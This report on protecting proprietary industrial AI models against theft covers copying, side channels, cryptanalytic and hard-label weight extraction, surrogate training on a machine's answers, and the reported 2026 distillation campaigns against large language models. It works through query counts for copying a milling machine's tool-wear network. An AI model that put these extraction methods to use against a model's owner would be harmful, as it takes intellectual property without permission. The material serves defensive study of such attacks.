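# Protecting Proprietary Industrial AI Models Against Copying and Theft

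## What is protected, and how it can be taken

An industrial AI model is a computer program that inspects, predicts or controls something in a manufacturing process. Its behaviour comes from training on data, whereas older software follows rules written by an engineer. Some models find scratches in photographs of sheet metal, some use vibration to predict when a bearing will fail, and some set speeds, temperatures or pressures while a machine runs. Developers usually sell these models inside equipment such as milling machines, cameras or control cabinets. The model stays in a customer's factory for years, where the developer has little control over who opens the equipment. Protecting the model means preventing customers, rivals and intruders from obtaining copies without the developer's consent, while keeping the machine working normally for the paying customer.

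Many of these models are neural networks. A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple step such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does much the same. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's answers match the right answers in a large set of recorded examples. The weights then contain what training extracted from those examples, though nobody can tell what that is by looking at them. Engineers use the term inference for computing an answer to a new input with a trained model.

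Suppose a company builds and sells milling machines, each of which runs a tool-wear model. The model is a small network that takes 20 sensor readings, such as motor current, cutting force, temperature and vibration at several points, and sets the feed rate, the speed at which the tool advances through the metal. A worn tool needs a slower feed, and a badly worn one should stop before it breaks. The network scores three settings (full, reduced and stop), and the machine uses the one with the highest score. If one layer of 64 units lies between the readings and the scores, the network has 20 × 64 = 1,280 weights leading into that layer, 64 × 3 = 192 leading out of it, and 64 + 3 = 67 offsets, one for each unit and each score. That makes 1,539 numbers, or about 6 kilobytes at four bytes each.

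The builder spent two years obtaining those 6 kilobytes. Technicians recorded thousands of cuts in a dozen alloys and repeatedly stopped the machine to measure the tool under a microscope, because training requires the true wear for every recording. Real models are also harder to make than to copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) cite the cost of computing and of collecting data, and note that searching for a good structure and training settings often costs more than training the final model.

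The simplest protection would be to keep the model out of customers' hands. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, advises developers to store weights on secure servers and not on local devices. This is impractical for the milling machine, which needs answers too quickly. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, its spindle turns 100 times a second, so if a distant server takes a tenth of a second to answer, the tool makes ten more turns before the machine slows down. Factory connections also fail, and when they do the machine should neither stop nor cut without the model's output. Many customers also refuse to let sensor data leave the site, because the data show what they make and how fast. The model therefore runs on an edge device, a computer in or beside the machine. Models for less urgent tasks, such as forecasting next month's maintenance, can stay on the developer's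 server if the customer will send the data.

### Four assets and four routes

The weights are the obvious thing to steal. RAND describes them as "the core intellectual property and operational logic" of the systems that use them. Someone who has both the weights and the model's structure can run the model on other hardware or train it further.

The structure is the arrangement the weights fit into: the number and type of layers, the input readings, and how the device scales those readings before they go in. A rival who has only the structure must still gather data and train a model, but skips much of the trial and error. Anyone can see part of the structure from where the builder mounted the sensors.

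Training data, here the recorded cuts with their wear measurements, normally stay with the builder. A rival who obtained them could train a model and keep improving it. Any recordings from customers' workshops would also expose those customers' processes.

A control algorithm, which is ordinary program code, surrounds the model. In the milling machine, it limits how abruptly the feed rate may change, overrides the model when a sensor fails, and determines when to call the operator. A thief who has the weights without this code can get advice about tool wear, but has no machine that can act on it safely.

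To copy the model file, a thief needs access to a place where it is stored, such as the edge device's memory chip, an update package, a backup or a service technician's laptop. The thief gets the exact weights and structure, and often the control program stored next to them. If the file is not encrypted, copying it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

Observing the running device demands more of a thief, who needs the device, measuring equipment and considerable skill to get information from side channels. These are physical traces, such as power use, timing and radio emissions, that vary with the numbers the chip handles. Jagielski and colleagues describe earlier work that recovered a network's weights by monitoring the power use of the microprocessor running it.

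Querying a model only requires supplying inputs and recording the answers. The owner of a milling machine can do this by unplugging the sensors, feeding artificial signals into the sockets and noting which setting the machine chooses. The thief then trains a new network, the surrogate, on the recorded pairs to give the same answers. Specialists call this extraction, and most research on it concerns models that companies offer over the internet. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that operators of such services can watch incoming queries for suspicious patterns, but no operator monitors the queries to a disconnected machine in a customer's hall.

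An insider, such as an engineer at the builder or a contractor with a login, can use the access the job already provides to take everything, including training data that never left the building. Outsiders can gain that access by deceiving an insider. In a survey of the sector's digital security by VDMA, the German machine builders' association, social engineering and phishing ranked as the biggest threat, ahead of human error and sabotage, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Current VDMA Study Shows Progress on Cyber-Resilience*.

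| Route | Weights | Structure | Training data | Control algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Exact | Exact | No | Often, as a compiled program |
| Observing the device | Sometimes, with effort | Often | No | In fragments |
| Querying the model | Rarely; usually a surrogate with other weights | By inference | At most hints | Only its visible effects |
| Insider | Exact | Exact | Yes | Yes, as source code |

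### Measuring a copy

A copied file is as good as the original. A surrogate may be better or worse, and researchers grade it in two ways. Write *f* for the original model and *g* for the surrogate, and take *N* test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with known right answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In the notation of Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, slightly simplified, the two measures are

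$$\text{Accuracy}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(g(x_i) = y_i\big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

The surrogate's accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original model, mistakes included.

Suppose the builder tests the tool-wear model on 100 cuts and it picks the right setting for 90. Surrogate A matches it on 88 of those 90 cuts and errs on the other two. On the ten cuts where the original is wrong, A repeats nine of the mistakes and gets one cut right. Its accuracy is (88 + 1)/100 = 89% and its fidelity is (88 + 9)/100 = 97%. Surrogate B is right on 87 of the 90 cuts and on eight of the ten that the original gets wrong. On the remaining two, it repeats one mistake and makes a different one. B is therefore more accurate than A, at (87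 + 8)/100 = 95%, but it copies the original less closely, with a fidelity of (87 + 1)/100 = 88%.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on what the attacker wants. A rival that sells competing machines wants accuracy and has no use for the original model's errors. Fidelity matters to someone who studies the copy to attack the original, for example by searching the copy for sensor readings that would make the original keep a broken tool running. Jagielski and colleagues call these two motives theft and reconnaissance. A supplier of replacement controllers may also need fidelity, because the customer has tuned a whole production line around the old controller's behaviour.

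Both scores depend on the test inputs. In an experiment on small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the extractor the same training set-up as the original, including the random starting values and the order of the data. The only remaining differences came from tiny irregularities in the graphics chips' arithmetic. Even so, fidelity reached only 93.7% on ordinary test pictures and fell to 65.7% on random noise. Likewise, a surrogate of the tool-wear model could agree with it almost everywhere in normal cutting but disagree when a sensor cable breaks.

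The formulas also assume that two answers either match or do not. This suits image classifiers, the subject of 47 of the 97 papers Oliynyk and colleagues gathered on copying a model's behaviour. If the tool-wear model instead gave a feed rate in millimetres per minute, exact matches would be rare, and a sensible test would count two answers as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance. That tolerance should depend on the process, since a 2% difference may be harmless when roughing a block of steel but ruinous when finishing a mould.

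### What counts as theft

In this report, stealing a model means obtaining, without the owner's permission, a working model derived from the owner's. Oliynyk and colleagues define model stealing more broadly, as an attack on confidentiality that aims to clone a model, wholly or partly, by approximating its behaviour or by finding out its architecture, training settings or weights. Their definition covers the techniques well, but it does not settle when a particular person has stolen a particular model, because the same techniques have legitimate uses.

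All three conditions are necessary. The result must work, so a thief with an encrypted file and no key has not yet succeeded. It must derive from the owner's model, whether through the file, the physical traces or the answers. The owner must also not have allowed that use in a licence or contract. Taking only the training data or the control algorithm is a different kind of theft and causes a different loss. Whether a court would grant a remedy is a separate question that depends largely on trade-secret law.

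A byte-for-byte copy is easy to judge once it is clear whether the copier had permission. A customer who backs up the edge device under the terms of sale has not stolen the model, but a rival who takes the same file from the customer's backup server has. A disguised copy is harder to identify. Jagielski and colleagues point out that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. For example, a unit that doubles its input, replaces negative values with zero and passes the result on with weight 3 gives the same output as one that quadruples its input and passes the result on with weight 1.5. A thief can rescale every unit in this way and shuffle their order, which changes almost every number in the file without changing how the machine behaves. A mismatch between two files therefore does not rule out theft. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding from the weights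 whether two networks always give the same output is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

A customer might fine-tune the shipped model by training it further on cuts from its own workshop. This changes the weights and the model's answers for the customer's favourite alloy, so fidelity drops. The tuned model still derives from the builder's model, so whether the customer has committed theft depends on what the builder permits. Many builders would welcome such tuning on the machine they sold. But the tuned model relies on the builder's two years of measurements as well as the customer's few weeks of data, so installing it on six machines from another manufacturer is theft under the definition unless the licence allows it.

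A rival can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one without copying its weights. This technique is called distillation, and developers use it every day to compress a large model into a small one that fits an edge device. Oliynyk and colleagues find that distillation can be used for stealing whenever the new model learns only from the old one's outputs and training begins after the old one is complete. The builder might distil its own large laboratory model in this way to make the 6-kilobyte version. The rival's method is technically the same, but the two cases differ in whose model supplies the outputs and on what terms, and the terms are often vague. If the contract has no clause on recording the machine's outputs, it is unclear whether the owner has withheld permission, and the answer depends on the law on reverse engineering.

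The last case is a rival who never touches the builder's machine but records similar cuts in similar steel and trains a similar network. The rival's model may agree with the builder's almost everywhere, but it is not theft, because nothing in it derives from the original. Some of this agreement is unavoidable. If two models are each right on 95% of the same cuts, both are right on at least 90% of them, so their fidelity to one another is at least 90%.

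In Jagielski and colleagues' main experiment, a network extracted from the original model matched it only slightly more closely than one trained independently. The original was an image classifier trained on a billion pictures from Instagram. They trained one network on its answers to 1.3 million public photographs and another, of the same design, on the public labels for those photographs. On a lenient score that considers a model's five most likely labels, the extracted network reached 94.6% fidelity to the original and the independent one 93.9%. With a larger network, the figures were 96.2% and 95.1%. Both networks were trained on the same photographs, which probably made them more alike than a real rival's model, trained on its own data, would be. Even so, a gap of about one percentage point is far too small to prove copying. An owner who suspects theft needs evidence that the other model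 was derived from theirs, such as access records, a deliberate mark in the model or a pattern of shared mistakes that two independent developers would be unlikely to produce.

### How often it happens

Machine builders have long experience with copied products, and German ones have tracked them since 2003. VDMA's *Industrial Security und Produktpiraterie* (2024), based on answers from 105 member companies, estimates the damage from counterfeiting at 4.1 billion euros a year, down from 6.4 billion in the 2022 survey. VDMA took the average loss that 47 companies estimated for themselves, 1.6% of revenue, and applied it to the sector's total revenue of 263.7 billion euros. The share of firms that reported piracy fell from 72% to 46% over the same two years. VDMA suggests that part of this drop may be artificial, because the 2024 questionnaire also covered cybersecurity for the first time and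 may have attracted companies without a piracy problem.

None of the 4.1 billion can be attributed to stolen models. VDMA counts counterfeits of all kinds, and the companies mostly reported copied components (58%), product designs (56%) and spare parts (42%). The answer options did not include software or models. The closest option, digital services, rose from 2% to 11%, or about five of the 45 companies.

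The survey is more useful for identifying who does the copying. Of the 33 companies that answered, 58% named competitors and 42% named professional large-scale counterfeiters. Only two companies (6%) named customers, down from 26% in 2022, but the sample is too small for this to reassure a builder whose customers hold the model.

Surveys that ask about AI directly also don't measure model theft on its own. Cisco (2025) surveyed 8,000 business leaders responsible for cybersecurity, and the most common type of AI-related incident was "model theft or unauthorized access", at 43%. A company whose model weights were stolen would give the same answer as one where a stranger logged in to an office chatbot. In IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The year before, IBM (2025) had found 13%,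 with another 8% unable to tell. All 602 organisations in the 2026 sample had suffered a data breach (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026), so the figure is not a rate among companies in general. A breach that targets an AI application also does not necessarily result in a stolen model.

The one survey that asked for descriptions of incidents, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found no clear case of a stolen model, although nine replies were too vague to classify and six concerned data breaches of an uncertain kind. Of the 139 practitioners surveyed, 17.3% had met some circumvention of their AI systems. Only five described a recognisable attack on machine learning: three cases of inputs that misled a model and two of corrupted training. Most respondents worked outside manufacturing, with healthcare and IT security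 the largest groups.

Only one respondent in that survey named model stealing when asked an open question about their most pressing security problem. After the researchers described the attack, several gave reasons to worry about it, mainly the loss of intellectual property and the help to competitors, and one feared that clients would reverse-engineer the company's models. Others thought it irrelevant to their use, in one case because the model was of little value without expert knowledge of the field. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports earlier interviews with 28 organisations, six of which chose model stealing as the attack that would hurt their business most.

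There is no usable figure for how often industrial models are stolen, and the low count of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a builder with 2,000 machines in the field cannot tell that one of them spent a weekend connected to a signal generator. Builders therefore have to plan from what a thief could gain and what each route would cost, rather than from past incidents.

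### Why a model makes an awkward secret

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher system should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and cryptographers still use this rule to decide what to keep secret. The rule works because a key is a convenient secret. It is short and random, so nobody can work it out from general knowledge. Its owner can give every customer a different key and replace any that leaks. A well-designed cipher also produces messages that reveal practically nothing about the key.

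The tool-wear model's 1,539 weights would make a poor key if one applied the rule and published the model's structure. Unlike a random key, which nobody can work out by study, the weights encode facts about steel and cutting tools, so a rival with similar recordings can arrive at much the same function. The weights are also the same in every machine, so anyone who extracts them from one machine has them for all. Replacing them after a leak achieves little, because the stolen version still judges tool wear as well as before. The weights must also be in usable form every time the processor computes an answer.

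Kerckhoffs's rule, that security should not depend on hiding how the encryption works, still holds for the protection around the model. The builder can encrypt the file with a published, well-tested cipher and a different key for each machine. This protects the file in storage, but the builder must also keep the key safe inside a device that the customer owns and protect the weights when the chip decrypts them. Encryption does not protect the model's answers, because the machine has to give them to whoever operates it. Each answer carries some information about the function the builder wants to hide.

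## Copying a model through its answers

How hard it is to extract a model depends on its type and on how much information each answer contains. If a linear model returns exact numbers, an attacker can solve for its weights with school algebra. With a neural network, the attacker can look for the inputs at which individual units switch on and calculate the weights from those, or can train a surrogate on the answers without recovering the weights.

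### Solving for the weights

Suppose a cheaper version of the milling machine estimates tool wear *y*, in micrometres, with a linear model that reads only the cutting force *F*, in kilonewtons, and the temperature *T*, in degrees Celsius:

$$y = w_1 F + w_2 T + b$$

To copy the model, the extractor must find the two weights and the offset, which takes three equations. The machine returns 38 micrometres for a force of 2 kilonewtons at 40 degrees, 41 for 3 kilonewtons at 40 degrees, and 48 for 2 kilonewtons at 60 degrees. One extra kilonewton adds 3 micrometres, so $w_1 = 3$. Twenty extra degrees add 10 micrometres, so $w_2 = 0.5$. The first answer then gives $b = 38 - 3 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 40 = 12$.

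A linear model with 20 inputs has 20 weights and one offset, so 21 exact answers determine it if none of them can be predicted from the others. In the small example, a third query with a force of 4 at 40 degrees would have returned 44, which the extractor could already predict, so the temperature weight would have remained unknown. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) credits Tramèr and colleagues with developing this attack on linear models in 2016.

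Rounding makes copying only slightly harder. If the machine displayed whole micrometres, each answer could be off by up to half a micrometre, and a step of 1 kilonewton would place $w_1$ between 2 and 4. A step of 10 kilonewtons would narrow that range to between 2.9 and 3.1.

Hiding the number altogether gives only limited protection. Suppose the machine has only a warning light, which comes on when the estimate reaches 50 micrometres. At 40 degrees the light comes on at 6 kilonewtons, and at 52 degrees it comes on at 4. An increase of 12 degrees therefore has the same effect as an increase of 2 kilonewtons, so $w_1$ is six times $w_2$. The extractor cannot tell whether the weights are 3 and 0.5 or 6 and 1 with everything else doubled, but the light behaves identically in both cases. Finding each switching point takes about a dozen queries, because each query halves the range in which it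 can lie, and twelve halvings shrink a range of 10 kilonewtons to less than 3 newtons. Copying a model with 20 inputs takes 20 such points, or about 240 queries.

### Finding where each unit switches

Each of the 64 units in the real tool-wear model is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The whole network behaves like one linear model as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value. Over its full range, the network behaves like many linear models joined along folds, each located where one unit switches.

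Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recover the weights from these folds. Suppose one unit adds

$$5 \times \max(0,\; 2x_1 + 3x_2 - 12)$$

to the network's output. It switches on along the line $2x_1 + 3x_2 = 12$, for example at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$. On one side of the line it adds nothing. On the other it raises the slope of the output by 5 × 2 = 10 in the direction of $x_1$ and by 5 × 3 = 15 in the direction of $x_2$. The other units do not switch at that point, so their contributions cancel when the extractor subtracts the slopes on one side from those on the other. Jumps of 10 and 15 mean that the unit's weights stand in the ratio 2 to 3, and the position of the fold gives the offset. The extractor cannot separate the factor 5 from the weights but does not need to, because a unit can be rescaled without changing what the network computes.

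To find a fold, the extractor compares the slopes at two distant inputs. If the slopes differ, some unit has switched between those inputs, and the extractor can locate the fold by repeatedly halving the interval. After recovering the first layer's weights, the extractor can calculate that layer's output for any input, treat that output as the input to the rest of the network, and repeat the search on the next layer.

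The fold does not show which side the unit is active on. Since $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$, a unit with all its signs reversed differs from the original only by a linear term, which other parts of the network could supply. The extractor therefore has to determine each unit's sign, and much of the later research is about this step.

Carlini and colleagues treat copying a model as breaking a cipher whose key is the model's weights. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers to withstand attackers who choose the inputs, but developers train networks for accuracy rather than for this kind of resistance. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) also describe a geometric difference in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* Changing one bit of a cipher's input scrambles its output, but a small change to a network's input changes its output in proportion, which is why slopes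 reveal information about the weights.

The table lists five of the networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted. The hyphenated numbers are the counts of inputs, units in each hidden layer, and outputs.

| Network | Weights | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 |

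The largest of these took less than an hour. For inputs between 0 and 1, no copy's output differed from the original's by more than a ten-millionth. To express such closeness, the researchers call two models *f* and *g* (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent if

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

so that the outputs differ by at most ε on all but a share δ of the inputs. Here ε is the tolerance that a model with a continuous output, such as a feed rate, needs.

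The tool-wear model has 1,472 weights, not counting offsets. Judging by the table, a customer who could read its raw scores would need a few hundred thousand queries to copy it. At ten answers a second, 300,000 queries take a little over eight hours.

That estimate is optimistic for the extractor, because Carlini and colleagues assumed that the extractor knows the model's structure, can submit any input and sees the unprocessed output, and that the model calculates with 64-bit numbers. Factory machines rarely meet all these conditions. A 12-bit converter behind a sensor socket distinguishes only 4,096 voltage levels, so the extractor can locate a fold only approximately. Many edge devices store weights as 8-bit integers. The control program may average several readings before passing them to the model, and if it mistakes an unusual combination of readings for a sensor failure, the extractor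 records the program's answer instead of the model's.

The only assumption Carlini and colleagues considered fundamental was that the units are ReLUs or others made of straight pieces. A builder could use smoothly curved units instead, but should not rely on them for protection, because *Normal Alignment* (2026) cites a newer attack by Asselineau and colleagues on networks with non-linear units.

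According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), the 2020 method was also practical only for very shallow networks, and the time needed to settle the signs grew exponentially. The paper presents a complete attack on deeper networks, with a running time that grows only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the network's size). Both methods still require the raw output.

### When the machine shows only its choice

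An observer sees only the setting the milling machine selects, not its scores. Cryptographers call this the hard-label case, and for several years nobody knew how to recover a model's weights from such outputs.

The folds can still be found indirectly. Every combination of the 20 readings is a point in a 20-dimensional space, and a boundary separates the points where the machine runs at full feed from those where it reduces the feed. Ito, Miura and Todo explain that this boundary is flat wherever no unit switches and bends where it crosses a fold. The extractor follows the boundary and records where it bends. The bends from each first-layer unit lie on one flat surface, and the tilt of that surface gives the unit's weights, apart from their scale and sign.

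*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents the first such attack and reports extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes the same attack as limited to classifiers with two labels and demonstrated only on networks with at most four units. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because four units would have 100,000 parameters only if each had about 25,000 inputs.

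Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues developed a method for larger networks that, by their analysis, requires work that grows only polynomially with network size. But their experiments relied on access that an outsider lacks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the experiments used the network's internal gradients to find the bends and compute the weights, and its internal records to sort the bends by unit. The paper also reports that, in a repeat of the sign step on a network with several layers of 64 units, some signs in the deep layers were wrong.

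Ito, Miura and Todo also dispute that the effort required always stays polynomial. In trained networks they found units that are active for almost every input. Such a unit causes no bend, so the extractor cannot measure it, yet it affects every later layer. Finding an input that switches it off takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. They instead infer the missing weights from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy behaves correctly as long as these units stay on.

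*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete label-only attack carried out on trained deep networks without any inside access. The method determines signs from bends the extractor has already collected. In a preliminary test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method was given exact information about the rest of the network. It found 506 of 510 signs from 50 bends per unit, while the older method found 337 from the same bends.

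The complete attack worked on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Copying each six-layer network required 400,000 bends. Every bend takes many queries, because the extractor must find the point and measure the boundary's tilt on both sides of it. The copies chose the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Those inputs were noise rather than pictures of digits or clothes, so the figure does not measure how often the copies agree with the originals in ordinary use.

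High agreement does not prove that an attack has found the right weights, though a thief who only wants a working controller does not need them. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), the attack recovered fewer signs correctly once the researchers withheld the original's weights from the sign step, but the final copy still agreed closely with the original.

The tool-wear model is easier to copy than these networks in that it has a single hidden layer, so errors cannot build up from layer to layer. But it also has more units than inputs, which makes each unit's sign harder to find. On the side where a unit is off, the boundary's tilt is a mixture of only the other units' weights. If a layer has fewer units than inputs, the extractor can find the sign by checking which of the two tilts is such a mixture. With 64 units and 20 readings, the other 63 units can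 normally produce any tilt, so this check doesn't reveal the sign until the extractor has ruled out most of them by other means.

### Training a surrogate on the answers

An extractor who can do without the original weights has a much simpler option, which is to train a surrogate as if the machine's answers were correct. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the recorded inputs, *f* the original and $g_\theta$ the surrogate with weights θ. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss

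$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

where ℓ measures how far the surrogate's answer is from the original's. For labels, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the label the machine chose. If the machine reduced the feed and the surrogate had given that setting a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. At a probability of 0.2 it is 1.61, and training pushes the weights harder. For a feed rate in millimetres per minute, the extractor would use the squared difference.

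If the machine displays probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for its *K* settings, the loss becomes $-\sum_k p_k \ln g_{\theta,k}(x)$, and each answer gives the copier more information. A cut that scores 52% for full feed and 47% for reduced feed lies close to the boundary between them, and one that scores 99% for full feed lies far from it, but the label alone would be the same for both.

This method needs neither ReLUs nor 64-bit arithmetic, it tolerates rounding and some noise, and the surrogate can have a different structure from the original. However, the surrogate is reliable only in the region the queries covered, so the choice of queries matters a great deal. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks on image classifiers by the data behind the queries. For the tool-wear model, their four categories would be data like the original's training set (recordings of similar cuts in similar steel),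 data from the same field but a different source (recordings from another make of milling machine), unrelated data (vibration data from a pump), and no real data at all (artificial signals).

The extractor can also choose queries as the attack proceeds. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that generate inputs on which the surrogate and the original disagree most, so that each new answer corrects an error. Other attacks start from a few real examples and alter them slightly to trace the boundary between labels. These attacks are usually used to find inputs that fool the original, and their surrogates perform the original task much worse. *D-ADD* also cites an attack that uses generated queries and works from labels alone. Its surrogates reached about 93% of the originals' performance on two standard sets of small colour photographs, and up to 98% on handwritten digits.

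Such percentages are difficult to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a few of the 47 papers on image classifiers stated what the attacker was assumed to know, and that some did not test the attacker they had described. Query budgets ranged from under ten thousand to over a million, and many papers reported only some of the relevant measures. As a result, only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared. A quarter of the possible combinations of attacker knowledge and access appear in only one or two papers.

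They also point out that published results can overstate how well an attack works. Many extractors start with a network already trained on a large public collection of pictures. If those pictures resemble the original model's training data, part of the surrogate's accuracy comes from that earlier training, not from the attack. An extractor of a tool-wear model would get less help of this kind unless a network already trained on similar machine signals was available.

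### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest reported cases of this kind of copying involve large language models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some exchanges, Claude was asked to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

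Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that industry partners confirmed this in some cases. Its post describes this evidence but does not include it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and argues in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips.

In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's post. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms of use. They also say the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

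Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 had come out in early 2025. These dates are a reason to treat the list with caution, though they do not disprove the main allegation.

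China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Earlier, in July, several independent researchers saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled an American model to build Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). The advisory later said that it had, and at the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

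If the allegations are broadly right, well-funded companies consider training on a rival's answers worth a large and sustained effort. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how many it would take to copy a small industrial model. The accused companies allegedly wanted general abilities such as programming and using software tools, which take a huge variety of examples to learn, while the tool-wear model performs one task using 20 numbers.

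Counting information gives a rough lower limit on the number of answers needed to copy the tool-wear model. Each answer is a choice among three settings, so it carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. About 1,400 of the model's 1,539 numbers affect its choices independently, since the rest only rescale units or shift all three scores together. Fixing each of the 1,400 to a precision of 8 bits takes about 11,200 bits, which requires at least 7,000 answers, however well the extractor chooses the inputs. Actual attacks need many more answers, but a surrogate that only has to work does not need all of these numbers to 8 bits.

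### What is different in a factory

Anthropic could recognise the campaigns because the traffic came through accounts that shared payment methods and had coordinated timing. A milling machine has no accounts, and its owner pays nothing per answer. At ten answers a second, a machine left running from Friday evening to Sunday evening gives 1.7 million answers. Copying is slower if the model needs a stretch of past input. If the wear estimate depends on the last two seconds of vibration, each query must be a two-second signal, and the same weekend yields 86,400 answers, still about twelve times the lower limit of 7,000.

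It is uncertain how well a surrogate of a tool-wear model would perform, because most of the evidence comes from image models. Oliynyk and colleagues found work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. The cases closest to a tool-wear model in the survey by Zhao and colleagues are path-planning models for self-driving cars and models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. Success in copying image models does not necessarily carry over to a model that reads vibration over time.

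Copying a controller poses a difficulty that copying a picture classifier does not, because each of the controller's outputs affects its next reading. A surrogate that sets the feed slightly too high heats the tool, so the next temperature reading is higher than it would have been under the original model. After a few minutes, the machine may reach a state that is not in the recordings the surrogate was trained on. A surrogate with 98% fidelity on recorded cuts could therefore run without harm or break a tool, and only a test on a running machine would show which.

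Mei and colleagues observe that anyone with enough samples from the original model's training distribution doesn't need extraction, because they can train a comparable model directly. This point is stronger in a factory than on the internet, since the customer's own machines produce the data. How much the data help depends on whether they come with the right answers. A plant that has recorded vibration for years also has a maintenance log showing when each bearing failed, so it can train a failure predictor without querying the builder's model.

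Tool wear is different because the sensor logs do not contain it and only the builder has measured it. The customer has plenty of inputs but lacks the labels, which the machine provides with every cut. A workshop that logs 400 cuts a day collects 100,000 pairs of readings and settings in 250 working days without unplugging a sensor. The pairs come from exactly the conditions in which the workshop would use the surrogate, but they include few badly worn tools. If one cut in 500 ends with a stop, the log contains only 200 examples of the decision that matters most. The customer could fill this gap by feeding in artificial signals or by measuring a few hundred worn tools under a microscope. The measurements would also correct some mistakes that the surrogate would otherwise copy from the original.

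## Limiting, altering and monitoring answers

A builder who cannot stop customers from querying a model still decides what it returns. The machine can give less information in each answer, add small errors, or refuse to answer when the inputs look suspicious. The builder can also train the network so its answers reveal less about individual weights. Researchers developed most of these defences for models that companies offer over the internet, where the operator sees every query and knows which account sent it.

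### Returning less

Suppose the milling machine's model set the feed rate as a number between 0 and 1,000 millimetres per minute, instead of choosing among three settings. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits. Rounding it to whole millimetres leaves 1,001 possible values, or $\log_2 1001 \approx 10$ bits. Fixing the weights takes roughly 11,200 bits, so it requires at least 11,200 divided by the number of bits per answer.

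| What the machine returns | Bits per answer | Minimum number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full 64-bit feed rate | 53 | 210 |
| Feed rate to the nearest 1 mm/min | 10 | 1,100 |
| Feed rate to the nearest 50 mm/min | 4.4 | 2,600 |
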